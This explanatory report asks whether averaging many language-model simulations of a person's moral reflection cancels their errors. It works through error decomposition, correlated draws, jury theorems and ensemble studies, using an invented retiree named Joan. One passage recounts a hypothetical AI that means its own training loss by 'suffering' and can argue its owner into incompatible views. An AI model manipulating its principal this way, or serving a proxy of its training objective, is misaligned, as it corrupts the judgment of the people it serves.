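# Can averaging many AI simulations of moral reflection cancel the errors they share?

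## Simulated reflection and the proposal to average it

Simulated reflection is the use of a language model to estimate a person's reflective view, which is what they would conclude about a moral question if they had the relevant facts and could think about it for a very long time. A simulated reflector is one run of a model prompted to reason as the person would after further reflection. A single run deserves little trust because the same model can give a different answer to the same prompt. The natural remedy is to run many simulations, called an ensemble, and combine their answers by a mean, a median or a vote. Whether an ensemble comes closer to the reflective view than a single run does depends on why single runs go wrong, and above all on whether they go wrong in the same direction.

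### Whose judgment, and how improved

Most people can remember wanting something they would not have wanted had they known more about it, and moral opinions seem open to the same kind of correction. Several philosophers have built on this idea, arguing that what is good or right depends on what a suitably improved judge would favour. Their theories differ mainly over who the judge is.

In Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, the moral judge is an ideal observer rather than any particular person. According to an encyclopedia summary on the site of EPFL, the Swiss technical university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake or passions in the matter, never contradicts himself, and is otherwise normal. The restriction to nonmoral facts keeps the theory from being circular. Jason Kawall, who calls Firth's perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the view,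 stresses that on this theory acts are right because the observer would favour them, not that he favours them because he detects that they are already right.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, explains a person's own non-moral good in terms of what an improved version of that person would want him to seek. The improved version of an individual A, called A+, has full information about himself and his circumstances, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make it worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. A+ considers what A should seek in A's actual situation, and may want something quite different for himself. For example, A could use more information, but A+ already has it all. Applying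 this account to a person's moral views is an extension, and the Lonnie example gives it only modest support, because dehydration has an established remedy and most moral questions have no established answer.

The version of simulated reflection best known in AI safety comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had a character closer to the one they wish they had. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, and that a helper who knows where the diamond is and still gives him box A has not really helped him. He proposed that a very powerful AI should extrapolate the volition of all humankind, including people's influence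 on one another, and act where the extrapolated wishes agree.

Yudkowsky also named three quantities, which he called ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how far those wishes contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person's present self. If spread and muddle grow too large, the kind of young AI he had in mind leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down, rather than guessing. A plain average has no such stopping rule, so it returns a number however unpredictable or contradictory the wishes are.

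### Where a language model comes in

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works from a readout of Fred's brain, or at least an approximate model of his mind. A language model instead takes a stretch of text and samples a likely continuation, piece by piece. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call the general operation predictive pattern completion and even use it as a model of how humans decide.

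To make a language model speak for somebody, a user writes a persona prompt describing that person. Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *Plurals*. When a user requests, for example, a male resident of California, their software draws a matching respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turns his demographics and political stances into a prompt. In three randomized experiments, they used simulated focus groups of this kind to help produce text for a particular audience. Real members of that audience chose the result over the model's unaided output in 75% of trials, so a persona prompt can carry some information about what a group likes. The experiments did not test whether the model represented any individual respondent accurately, and they did not require anyone to reflect at length.

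To simulate reflection, the user adds an instruction such as "Reason as this person would after years of study and argument, and report where they end up." Calling the procedure simulated reflection does not guarantee that it simulates reflection. Yudkowsky remarks that the term "volition-extrapolating dynamic" could equally well be applied to a process that replaces Fred, the person in his example, with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

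A short description of a person leaves many moral questions unaddressed. Suppose the prompt gives a woman's age, job, church attendance and votes, and the question concerns something she has never discussed. The model will normally produce an answer anyway, because it can sample a likely continuation without any evidence about her in particular. It fills the gap with patterns from its training, which reflect what people in general, people who resemble her, or people who write about such questions tend to say, and also the kinds of answer the developer rewarded in later tuning. The model prior is the answer the model tends towards in this situation.

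Some reliance on a prior is sensible. A doctor who knows only a new patient's age starts from what is common at that age. But the people who write at length about a moral question are rarely a representative sample of those who might one day think about it. The instruction to reflect probably makes this problem worse, because as the simulated reasoning moves further from anything the person has said, her own record constrains it less and more of the conclusion comes from the prior.

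### Joan and the wild animals

Joan is an invented example, a retired schoolteacher who has filled in a long questionnaire and kept copies of her letters. She gives money to a dog shelter, eats meat, thinks factory farms are a disgrace, and votes for whoever promises to leave the countryside alone. She never mentions the suffering of wild animals, such as fledglings that starve in the nest or mice riddled with parasites. The question is how much weight, from 0 to 100, Joan would give to that suffering after long reflection. A weight of 0 means it does not matter, and 100 means it matters as much as equal suffering in a human.

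The concern for dogs and farm animals in Joan's record could grow into concern for anything that feels pain, but her love of unspoilt countryside could instead harden into the view that people should not try to correct nature. Suppose five simulated reflectors return 55, 70, 61, 48 and 66, which average 60. Each number is a draw, meaning one sampled answer from one model under one prompt. If Joan's reflective view is really 30, all five draws are too high. The shared error is the part of the error that the draws have in common, and the idiosyncratic error is the part that differs from draw to draw. Averaging more draws shrinks only the idiosyncratic error.

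The 30 was stipulated, though, and nobody could look it up. The simplest reason is that Joan has not done the reflecting and never will, so asking her today yields her present opinion. One could explain a simulated conclusion to her and see whether she accepts it. This is a useful check for what Yudkowsky calls short distances, where the person readily agrees once she hears the reasoning, but it fails for a conclusion she could reach only after years of study. Railton adds in a footnote that giving someone the required information and capacities may disturb the preferences one set out to measure.

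There may also be no single number to find. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that what is valuable relative to a person is whatever some idealized version of that person would value. On this view, the idealization can't be checked against an independent truth, because its output is what makes an answer correct. That output may depend on accidents. Joan might reach a different answer depending on whether she reads the ecologists or the utilitarians first. There is also no obvious point at which to stop idealizing. Carlsmith considers defining his values by what ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years of carefully checked thought, then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

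Railton was more hopeful about this. People's desires seem to respond in fairly definite ways to small changes in their beliefs, so a long chain of small changes might lead all the way to A+, provided that their order makes no difference. He grants that this is "a big 'if'". Carlsmith allows that idealized selves who disagree about a lot can still agree on something. For example, none of the plausible versions of him wants to spend his resources on eating bricks. For Joan, that kind of agreement might rule out the ends of the scale and leave a wide range in the middle.

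The gap between 48 and 70 in the five draws could mean that the model is noisy or that Joan herself might go either way, which is spread in Yudkowsky's sense. We can't tell which from the numbers alone. We will also never be able to check a simulated Joan against an outcome, as a weather forecaster can check whether it rained. Evidence about the accuracy of averaging therefore has to come from similar tasks that do have answers, and somebody then has to argue that it applies to simulated reflection.

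### Three things one can pool

"Averaging simulations" can mean several quite different operations.

One way to average is to pool repeated simulations of the same person. A user runs the simulation of Joan fifty times on one model, perhaps with slight changes to the prompt. The pooled answer is an estimate of Joan's single reflective view, if she has one, so averaging is at least an appropriate method.

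Another option is to pool simulations of different people, such as Joan, her neighbour the gamekeeper, and a thousand others. If one person's simulation answers 20 and another's answers 80, neither need be wrong, because the two people may go on disagreeing however long they think. Averaging their answers would then discard information about that disagreement, and it would require a choice about whose views count and for how much. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a small version of the problem in data labelling, where taking the majority label can silence minority views and produce a blurred "pseudo-human" who matches no actual annotator. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority either. In his scheme, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people who disagree share some deeper objective waiting to be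 discovered. They think societies hold together through ways of settling conflicts among members who still disagree. If so, there would be little for an average of everybody's extrapolated values to measure.

One can also pool different models that all simulate the same person, for example by asking models from several developers about Joan and combining their answers. The models may have different priors, so an error that appears in every draw from one model may not be shared by all of them.

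Whether averaging cancels error is a question about estimation. It arises for repeated simulations of one person and for several models that simulate one person, and the rest of this report mainly concerns these two cases. Pooling different people raises a problem that even perfect simulations would not solve. But if Joan's reflection could lead to several equally legitimate conclusions, averaging simulations of her is also partly a choice. Carlsmith points out that having one's idealized selves average, vote or negotiate brings back the question of which procedure to use and why.

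### Many civilizations or one extrapolated self

Besides the statistical reasons, people also want many simulations because they distrust any single reasoner. Wei Dai raised this concern in an exchange he began on an online forum. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* introduces him as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and for long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. He asked what someone should do if they have a vast amount of computing power but can trust neither their own philosophical competence nor their AI's. He suggested simulating a diverse range of civilizations, to avoid falling into the same cognitive traps every time, and looking at how their philosophical conclusions are distributed, perhaps picking out the civilizations that seem especially good at philosophy.

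Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Wei Dai with a story about an obedient AI that has already shown poor judgment. It says that only reducing suffering matters, but when questioned, it turns out to mean by "suffering" something like its own training loss, the quantity that training reduces. It can also argue its owner into several incompatible views without saying anything it believes false. Kokotajlo said the classic response is to ask the AI to predict what you would conclude if you were smarter and had longer to think, and to have it explain where the answer depends on the starting conditions. He also asked Wei Dai why, if you can trust the AI to pick out the reasoning that would appeal to you, you wouldn't trust it to do ten thousand years of philosophy by itself, in styles you would recognize as sound.

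Wei Dai answered that he might be too corrupted or biased to serve as the starting point. He would also lock the whole unfiltered set of outcomes in a secure database instead of reading through a list of appealing arguments. He would then run simple, safe algorithms on the database to find what share of civilizations think they have solved ethics, how many clusters of solutions there are, and which features of a civilization correlate with which conclusions. He would decide what was safe to look at only after gathering these statistics.

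Counting clusters addresses the worry about persuasion better than the worry about bias. It keeps disagreement visible, which a mean would hide, and a crude counting algorithm is hard to sway with arguments. But the method needs a source of diversity. Wei Dai was imagining far more computing power than anyone has, enough to simulate whole societies in detail. If a single language model writes the thousand civilizations, its prior influences every one of them, and a cluster that contains 80% of them may reflect the model more than ethics. Asking one AI for one's own extrapolated view has the same weakness more plainly, since the result depends entirely on one predictor.

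That leaves three positions on what to do about Joan. The first is to average more, on the grounds that much of the error in a single simulation is noise and extra draws take little compute. The second is that averaging leaves the shared error in place. If the model's prior puts Joan at 60, averaging ten thousand draws will give a very precise estimate of 60 that is no closer to 30. The third is to build in independence by using models or methods that err for different reasons, though how much independence is achievable is disputed.

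## Which errors averaging removes and which it leaves

All three positions on Joan share the same arithmetic but differ on how large its terms are. The first step is to split the error of a single draw into parts.

### Three parts of one error

Take one question, such as how much weight Joan would give to the suffering of wild animals, and suppose that a user asks several models for several draws each. The error of a draw is its answer minus Joan's reflective view, and it splits into three parts:

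error of a draw = b + c + u

The term b is the average error across all the models the user might have asked, and every draw shares it. The term c is how far one model's typical error is from b, and it is the same for all draws from that model. The term u is the random error in a single draw. By definition, c averages to zero over models and u averages to zero over draws.

Suppose the user takes the mean of K draws from each of M models. If the models' own errors are unrelated to one another, and the accidents of separate draws are too, the expected squared error of the mean is

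b² + var(c)/M + var(u)/(MK)

where var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Every extra draw shrinks the last term. Only extra models shrink the middle one. The first term, b², stays the same whatever the user does with M and K.

Joan's five draws were 30 points too high on average. In a milder, invented case, suppose b is 12 points, c has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 6, and u has one of 10. The expected squared error of one draw is then 144 + 36 + 100 = 280, so the root-mean-square error is about 16.7 points. Averaging 100 draws from one model reduces the last term from 100 to 1 and the root-mean-square error to about 13.5. Spreading those 100 draws evenly over ten models also reduces the middle term from 36 to 3.6, which brings the error to about 12.2. Adding more models and draws can bring the error closer to 12 but not below it, because b stays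 the same.

The first ten draws from one model provide most of the gain, bringing the error down to 13.8 points. Another ninety lower it by only about a third of a point. The benefit of averaging depends mainly on b. If b were zero, one draw would be off by about 11.7 points and the ten-by-ten ensemble by only 2.1.

How the user sets up the ensemble determines which term an influence belongs to. If every simulation uses the same prompt, the effect of the prompt's wording is part of b (or of c, where models react to it differently). If each draw gets its own wording, much of that effect moves into u and averages out. Joan's letters are the same in every simulation, so if they give a misleading picture of her, the resulting error is in b. The formula assumes that the c's are unrelated, which is doubtful for five models from one developer, and those five might count for little more than one.

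Taking the median instead of the mean does not remove the shared error b. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives the general reason, which is that an error common to all the answers shifts the combined answer by the same amount. If every answer rises by 12, so do the mean, the median and the trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme answers before averaging). The median does protect against a stray answer. If five draws are 40, 41, 42, 43 and 95, the mean is 52.2 and the median is 42. But if Joan's reflective view is 30, the median is still 12 points too high.

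Fortuna and Bertalanič add that this floor does not apply to a procedure that uses information beyond the answers, such as a correction learned from questions whose true answers are known. Nobody has a set of moral questions paired with Joan's reflective answers, so this exception is hard to use here.

### Independent draws that go wrong together

People who argue about averaging often say that the draws are or are not independent, but "independent" has two senses here. The same draws can be independent in one sense and strongly dependent in the other.

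In one sense of independence, the question stays fixed. Suppose a model's typical answer about Joan is 45 and one draw comes out at 53. If the runs are separate, that 8-point deviation doesn't help us predict how the next draw will deviate from 45, so the draws are independent given the question.

In the other sense, the question varies. Over a hundred moral questions, the model's typical answer will be much too high on some and much too low on others. If one draw on a question was 15 points too high, a second draw on the same question was probably too high as well. The two draws' errors are therefore correlated across questions, although neither draw influenced the other.

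The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns about the same confusion in the case of human voters. Votes can be statistically dependent even when nobody influences anybody else, as in a secret ballot, because voters who never meet may have heard the same lying witness. Simulations of Joan also have many common causes, including the model itself, the text it was trained on and Joan's own record.

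Fortuna and Bertalanič tested both senses of independence on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up easily. Within a given question and batch of runs, the deviations of two draws from one model had a correlation close to zero. Across questions, the errors of two such draws correlated at about 0.9. Draws can therefore be independent in the first sense even though averaging them achieves little. Some dependence of the first kind appeared when they ignored the batch, because some batches had used a different version of the prompt, which affected every draw in the batch. Keeping the prompt the same across batches can fix that, but it won't change a model's typical answer to a question.

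The value of b differs from question to question, so it can average to zero across questions even when it is large on each one. If b is +12 on half of the questions and −12 on the other half, the models have no overall lean, but b² is 144 on every question. An audit that checked only whether the models lean too high on average would miss these errors.

### What correlated draws are worth

The correlation across questions determines the effective number, meaning how many independent members would carry as much information as the members at hand. Suppose there are N members whose errors average zero over questions, all with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is (σ²/N) × [1 + (N−1)ρ]. For n independent members, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

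n = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

The formula is usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish, whose 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* dealt with a similar problem. A pollster learns less from ten interviews with neighbours than from ten with strangers, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Error correlation ρ | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
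|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the running case, suppose now that b has a typical size of 12 across questions and that its sign varies. Two draws from one model share b and c, so their errors correlate at 180/280, or 0.64, and a hundred such draws are worth about 1.55 independent ones. Two draws from different models share only b, so their errors correlate at 0.51, and averaging across models can't be worth more than 1.94 independent draws. These figures are another form of the three-part formula, since dividing 280 by 1.55 gives about 181, the squared error for a hundred draws from one model.

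Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established the classical result for forecasters. They considered a decision maker who consults several sources whose errors follow a joint distribution, focusing mainly on the normal case. They showed that positively dependent sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on their combined precision "tend to be remarkably low". When all pairs of experts are equally correlated, their analysis gives Kish's formula. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically and described the information added by one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

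*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's judgment as a weighted average of the available cues plus random noise. In the symmetric version of the model, two experts' judgments correlate more strongly when the cues correlate with each other, when there are more cues, and when the experts weight them alike. They correlate less when the judgments are noisier. In one case the paper describes, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average.

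A figure like that needs care, because the effective number depends on the correlation between forecasters' errors, and two good forecasters will agree partly because both are right. But the same mechanism applies to simulated reflection, because every simulated Joan works from the same questionnaire and letters, and models trained on similar text probably weight them in similar ways.

Because noise lowers the correlation, the effective number can mislead anyone who uses it as a score. If a user raises the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, the standard deviation of u might rise from 10 to 20. The correlation between two draws from one model would then fall from 0.64 to 0.31, and the ceiling on the effective number would double from about 1.6 to 3.2. But one draw would be off by 24.1 points instead of 16.7, and averaging unlimited draws from that model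 would still leave an error of 13.4 points. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič never treat a lower correlation as sufficient evidence of diversity. They credit a change with reducing the common error only if that error falls and the combined answer improves.

### When disagreement helps

Disagreement among the members has a precise relation to the error of their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the disagreement within an ensemble its ambiguity, and their result is now known as the ambiguity decomposition. For any set of numerical answers to one question,

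squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the members from their own mean. This is an identity, so it needs no assumption about independence. For Joan's five original draws, the squared errors average 961.2 and the spread is 61.2. The difference is 900, the square of the 30 points by which the mean was wrong.

Since the spread cannot be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. A single member can still be more accurate than the mean. The closest of Joan's five draws, 48, missed by only 18 points, though nobody could have identified it without knowing the answer.

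More spread doesn't necessarily mean less error. The table below shows why by changing Joan's five draws in three ways.

| Five answers (true value 30) | Average squared error of members | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 70, 61, 48, 66 | 961 | 61 | 900 |
| 50, 80, 62, 36, 72 | 1,145 | 245 | 900 |
| 55, 70, 61, 48, 20 | 722 | 289 | 433 |
| 55, 70, 61, 48, 100 | 1,682 | 328 | 1,354 |

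In the second row, each answer is twice as far from 60 as it was originally. The spread quadruples, but the members' average error rises by just as much, so the mean is no more accurate. In the third row, the last answer changes to 20, just on the other side of the truth, and the error of the mean falls by more than half. In the last row, that answer changes to 100 instead. The spread is about as large as in the third row, but the mean is much less accurate than it was originally.

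Krogh and Vedelsby advise increasing the disagreement among an ensemble's members, which they call ambiguity, provided that the members' individual errors do not increase. They trained five small neural networks to learn a simple square wave from 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each to make them disagree more. The ensemble's error was the same as when no examples were withheld. The extra disagreement seems only to have offset the increase in the members' individual errors. They report that under other set-ups, the curve relating ensemble error to the number of withheld examples could take almost any form.

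A user simulating Joan can calculate the spread because it depends only on the answers, but can't calculate the members' average error without knowing the truth. A large spread guarantees large errors among the members, since their average squared error can never be smaller than the spread. The errors can still be large when the spread is small, and Krogh and Vedelsby note that strongly biased networks tend to agree with one another.

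### Voting can make a shared error worse

The ensemble can answer a yes-or-no moral question by majority vote. One such question is whether Joan, after long reflection, would want people to intervene in nature to relieve the suffering of wild animals. The best-known argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the theorem assumes that the voters are independent and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability converges to 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among nine voters is right about 73% of the time, and one among 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

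When each draw is more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding independent draws makes the majority less likely to be right. If each draw is right with probability 0.4, the majority of nine independent draws is right about 27% of the time. With 101 draws, the figure falls to about 2%.

When draws share an error, a vote can do more harm than a mean. Averaging more draws leaves the shared error at its original size. But if the model leans even slightly toward a wrong answer, a large vote will almost always pick that answer, so a single draw would be right more often than a vote of a hundred. With three or more options, the right answer can win a large vote with a probability below one half, as long as it is the model's most common answer. For example, at 40% it would beat two wrong answers at 30% each.

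Condorcet's optimistic case requires draws that are independent and each right more than half the time, so the user can't rely on it just because the model is right more often than not overall. Separate draws on a single question are independent, but on some questions each draw will be right less than half the time. The draws may well be right more than half the time across all questions, but then they are no longer independent. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises, which are almost never justified together.

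Suppose a model's draws are right with probability 0.8 on 70 questions out of 100 and with probability 0.4 on the other 30. A single draw is right 68% of the time. Condorcet's formula, applied to that average, predicts 87% accuracy for a majority vote of nine draws and near certainty for a vote of 101. The actual figures are 77% and 71%. The first few votes improve accuracy on the easy questions. Further votes mostly make the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard ones, so overall accuracy falls towards 70%.

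Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with more defensible premises, on which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The encyclopedia's version requires competence to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The invented model breaks this condition because it is right 40% of the time on 30 questions and 60% on none, so a larger vote can do worse than a smaller one. Even when the condition holds, a group's accuracy converges, as the group grows, to the share of cases in which the common evidence points the right way, plus half of those in which it points neither way.

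A more sophisticated rule than counting votes may not help much either. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) gave each model a hidden score on each question, which combines a factor shared by all the models with noise specific to that model. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If every pair of hidden scores is equally correlated, the error rate of even the best possible decision rule levels off above zero as the number of models grows. For models that are each right 70% of the time, with hidden scores correlated at 0.5, their formula gives an error rate that levels off at about 23%, compared with 30% for a single model. The theorem would not cover a group containing a model that failed for quite different reasons, because it assumes equal correlation.

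Condorcet's calculation can still serve as a baseline for real ensembles. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that nine language models voting independently would reach about 94% accuracy on one task, judging how two sentences relate. They actually reached about 72%.

Even a perfectly varied set of models would face one more limit. According to the encyclopedia, all the influences on a group, including all of its evidence, may fail to settle what the right answer is, in which case a group of any size can be wrong. Suppose a second woman, Ruth, has filled in the questionnaire exactly as Joan did and written the same letters word for word. After long reflection, Joan would oppose intervening in nature and Ruth would favour it. The ensemble receives the same text for both women, so if it gives them the same answer, it is wrong about one of them.

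## The case for averaging many simulations

This arithmetic doesn't show how large the shared error is. The case for averaging is that the shared error is often small compared with the errors that cancel, in which case an ensemble would do far better than one run. Evidence for this pattern comes from moral dilemmas, guesses about photographs, advertising data and survey experiments.

### Noise from the form of the question

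If a user asks a model whether it approves of an action, and separately whether it opposes the same action, the model may well answer no both times. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigated where such contradictions come from, using twenty established moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, one option does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. The experiment ran about 1.35 million trials on ten models from three developers, in 23 configurations.

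A yes-or-no answer mixes three things: the verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and that option's position on the page. Huang separated them by reversing each one independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model picks the greater-good course 40% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 80% of the time when it means answering "no". The 40-point gap measures the model's bias toward answering "no". The average, 60%, estimates its actual stance, because the bias lowers one figure and raises the other.

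The pulls can be very large. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It had almost no tendency to reject the proposals themselves. Asking this model one yes-or-no question in one fixed form would therefore reveal little about its moral stance.

Despite this noise, Huang found that the models' stances were fairly stable. The models also rated how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions of the question that varied the scale, its direction, the wording and the course being rated. Stance estimates from equivalent versions typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the models instead stated their decisions in free text and a second model classified them, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. This supports averaging,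 because the answers to different versions of a question seem to scatter around a common answer.

The question's form has to vary from draw to draw because, as Huang notes from earlier work, the yes-no bias is stable across repeated runs. Matched pairs of opposite wordings are better than random rewordings, because ten random versions might include seven in which "yes" favours intervening in nature, while a matched pair always has one version in which "yes" favours intervening and one in which "no" does.

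Some biases are also easy to miss. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no reasoning requested, looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whatever the question. Shuffling the labels and the order of the options cannot cancel that preference, so the user also has to ask both whether the model approves and whether it opposes, and then average the two. Even this can fail to recover a stance, because if a model answers "yes" to both versions every time, the balanced average is exactly 50%, even when its ratings clearly favour one side.

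Huang measured the models' own stances, without asking them to speak for a particular person. Simulations of Joan probably suffer from the same form effects, and balanced prompts should remove much of them. The user would then see more clearly what stance the model attributes to Joan, though the model may still be wrong about her.

### Models that err in different directions

Rewording a question cannot remove a model's own bias, but a second model may be biased in the opposite direction. In the best-known early test, the "silicon crowd" of 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues pooled twelve language models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions. The pooled forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the combined forecasts of 925 people, according to a summary in *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026).

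Talebirad and colleagues then compared two sources of variety, different models and random sampling from one model. They showed photographs to three models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta and asked for a person's weight, a small object's weight, or a product's price on Amazon. Each task had 100 items. For the two weight tasks, they also sampled each model 15 times at each of five temperatures.

They recommend asking each model once at temperature 0, where its answers hardly vary, and taking the median of the three answers. On average, this median was closer to the truth than 68% of the individual guesses. Sampling at higher temperatures cost more and brought no significant improvement. The three-part formula gives a reason to expect this, since a higher temperature mainly adds noise that averaging then removes.

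In one of the paper's examples, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high. Taking the median doesn't offset these errors against each other, because the median of three answers is always one of the three. On any single photograph, it can't be better than the best model's answer or worse than the worst model's. According to the paper's abstract, the ensemble outperforms any single model, but according to its results section, single models occasionally had lower error. The ensemble did protect against picking the wrong model, since no single model was best on every task. That would be an advantage with Joan, because nobody can find out which model simulates her best.

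Still, a combined estimate can beat most single guesses and be far off. When the models saw only the photograph, the combined price estimate was off by 88% on average. Adding the product's title reduced the error to 45%. Telling them a person's height or an object's dimensions made no significant difference, and Talebirad and colleagues suggest that extra information helps most when it resolves the main uncertainty. If so, one letter in which Joan mentions starving fledglings could help more than a thousand extra draws.

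The paper's experiments also used only three models, and all the tasks were visual. Its mathematical model assumes that different models' errors are only weakly correlated, but the experiments do not measure that correlation. The benefit of adding models to a simulation of Joan depends heavily on it.

### Ten personas instead of one expert

A user can also ask the model to answer as different people. In *Social Agents* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Borah and colleagues gave a single model ten persona prompts that differed in traits such as age, gender, occupation and interests. Each simulated person wrote a short rationale and then gave a score, without seeing the others' answers. For numerical tasks, the system took the mean of the ten scores.

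The eleven tasks came mostly from marketing. They included predicting how often people click on an advertisement, how much revenue it brings in, how likeable a webpage is, and how well viewers remember a video. None involved a moral question. On most tasks, the model saw five similar examples with the correct answers, so it did not have to rely on its prior alone.

The main baseline was the same model with a single prompt that cast it as an expert. Across all tasks and models, the personas did 21.5% better on average. The gain was 30.5% on tasks that call for an immediate reaction, such as liking a webpage, and 9.9% on more interpretive ones, such as identifying the persuasive strategy of an advertisement. For GPT-4o, the average percentage error in predicting click rates fell from about 72% to about 48%.

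The largest gain, 164%, is a relative rise in the correlation between GPT-4o's webpage ratings and people's ratings. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the baseline must have been below about 0.38, so the personas improved on a weak starting point.

Comparing ten answers with one also can't show whether any improvement came from the personas or just from having more answers. As a control, Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore averaged repeated calls with the same expert prompt for click rates and webpage ratings. Additional calls soon stopped reducing the error, which ended up larger than with the personas. Changing the temperature made almost no difference to the click-rate predictions, much as in the experiments with photographs. So far, the results of both papers indicate that random sampling is a poor source of variety.

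They differ over what to use instead. In *Social Agents*, one model with ten personas did better than several models without personas, whereas in *Wisdom of the Machines* the gains came from changing the model. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. A suitcase weighs the same no matter who looks at it, but *Social Agents* measured a webpage's likeability as the average opinion of many different people. An expert may dislike a page that most visitors enjoy. Simulating ten visitors fits that measure better, so the improvement probably comes partly from replacing a badly matched prompt and only partly from errors cancelling.

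This limits what carries over to Joan, because the average opinion of ten personas with different ages and occupations is not an estimate of hers. A closer equivalent would keep Joan's record fixed and vary her route to a conclusion. In one run she reads the ecologists first, in another she reads the utilitarians first, and in a third she argues it out with a friend. These routes might produce more useful variety than resampling one prompt, but the marketing experiments do not test that.

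The paper also compared the simulated webpage ratings with those of real people of the same age and gender. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.71 for men aged 18 to 24, but only 0.22 to 0.25 for people over 55. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that the training text overrepresents younger internet users. Joan, a retired schoolteacher, belongs to the group the model matched worst, and all ten of her simulated routes would draw on the same limited text from older people.

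### Simulated respondents and real experiments

The most impressive evidence for simulated crowds comes from a study of survey experiments that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups of people, then measure a message's effect by comparing the groups' answers. For example, they might test whether a paragraph about flood damage raises support for a carbon tax.

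The researchers collected 70 such experiments from the United States, all preregistered, meaning the original teams had recorded their plans in advance. The experiments used nationally representative samples and included 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages and survey questions, along with profiles of fictitious respondents. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, the profiles gave each respondent's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and general outlook. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as they would have with real respondents.

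The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. It also did well on experiments whose results were not public when its training data ended, so it cannot simply have memorized them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also made accurate predictions.

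The team ran a second test on 15 megastudies, which are large projects that try many interventions at once. Across their 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. An optimist would say this is close to what simulated reflection needs, because a model that has never seen the answer can use a description of people to predict roughly how a new argument will affect them. Reflection partly involves encountering new arguments, so the skill seems relevant.

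But two features of the test made it easier than simulating Joan. First, the test measured effects, which are differences between two groups, so errors common to both groups cancel out. Suppose real support for a tax is 50% in one group and 55% in the other, and the model overestimates both by 15 points, at 65% and 70%. Its estimate of the effect, 5 points, is still correct. The weight Joan gives wild animals is a single value, not a difference, so a 15-point error would remain in the answer.

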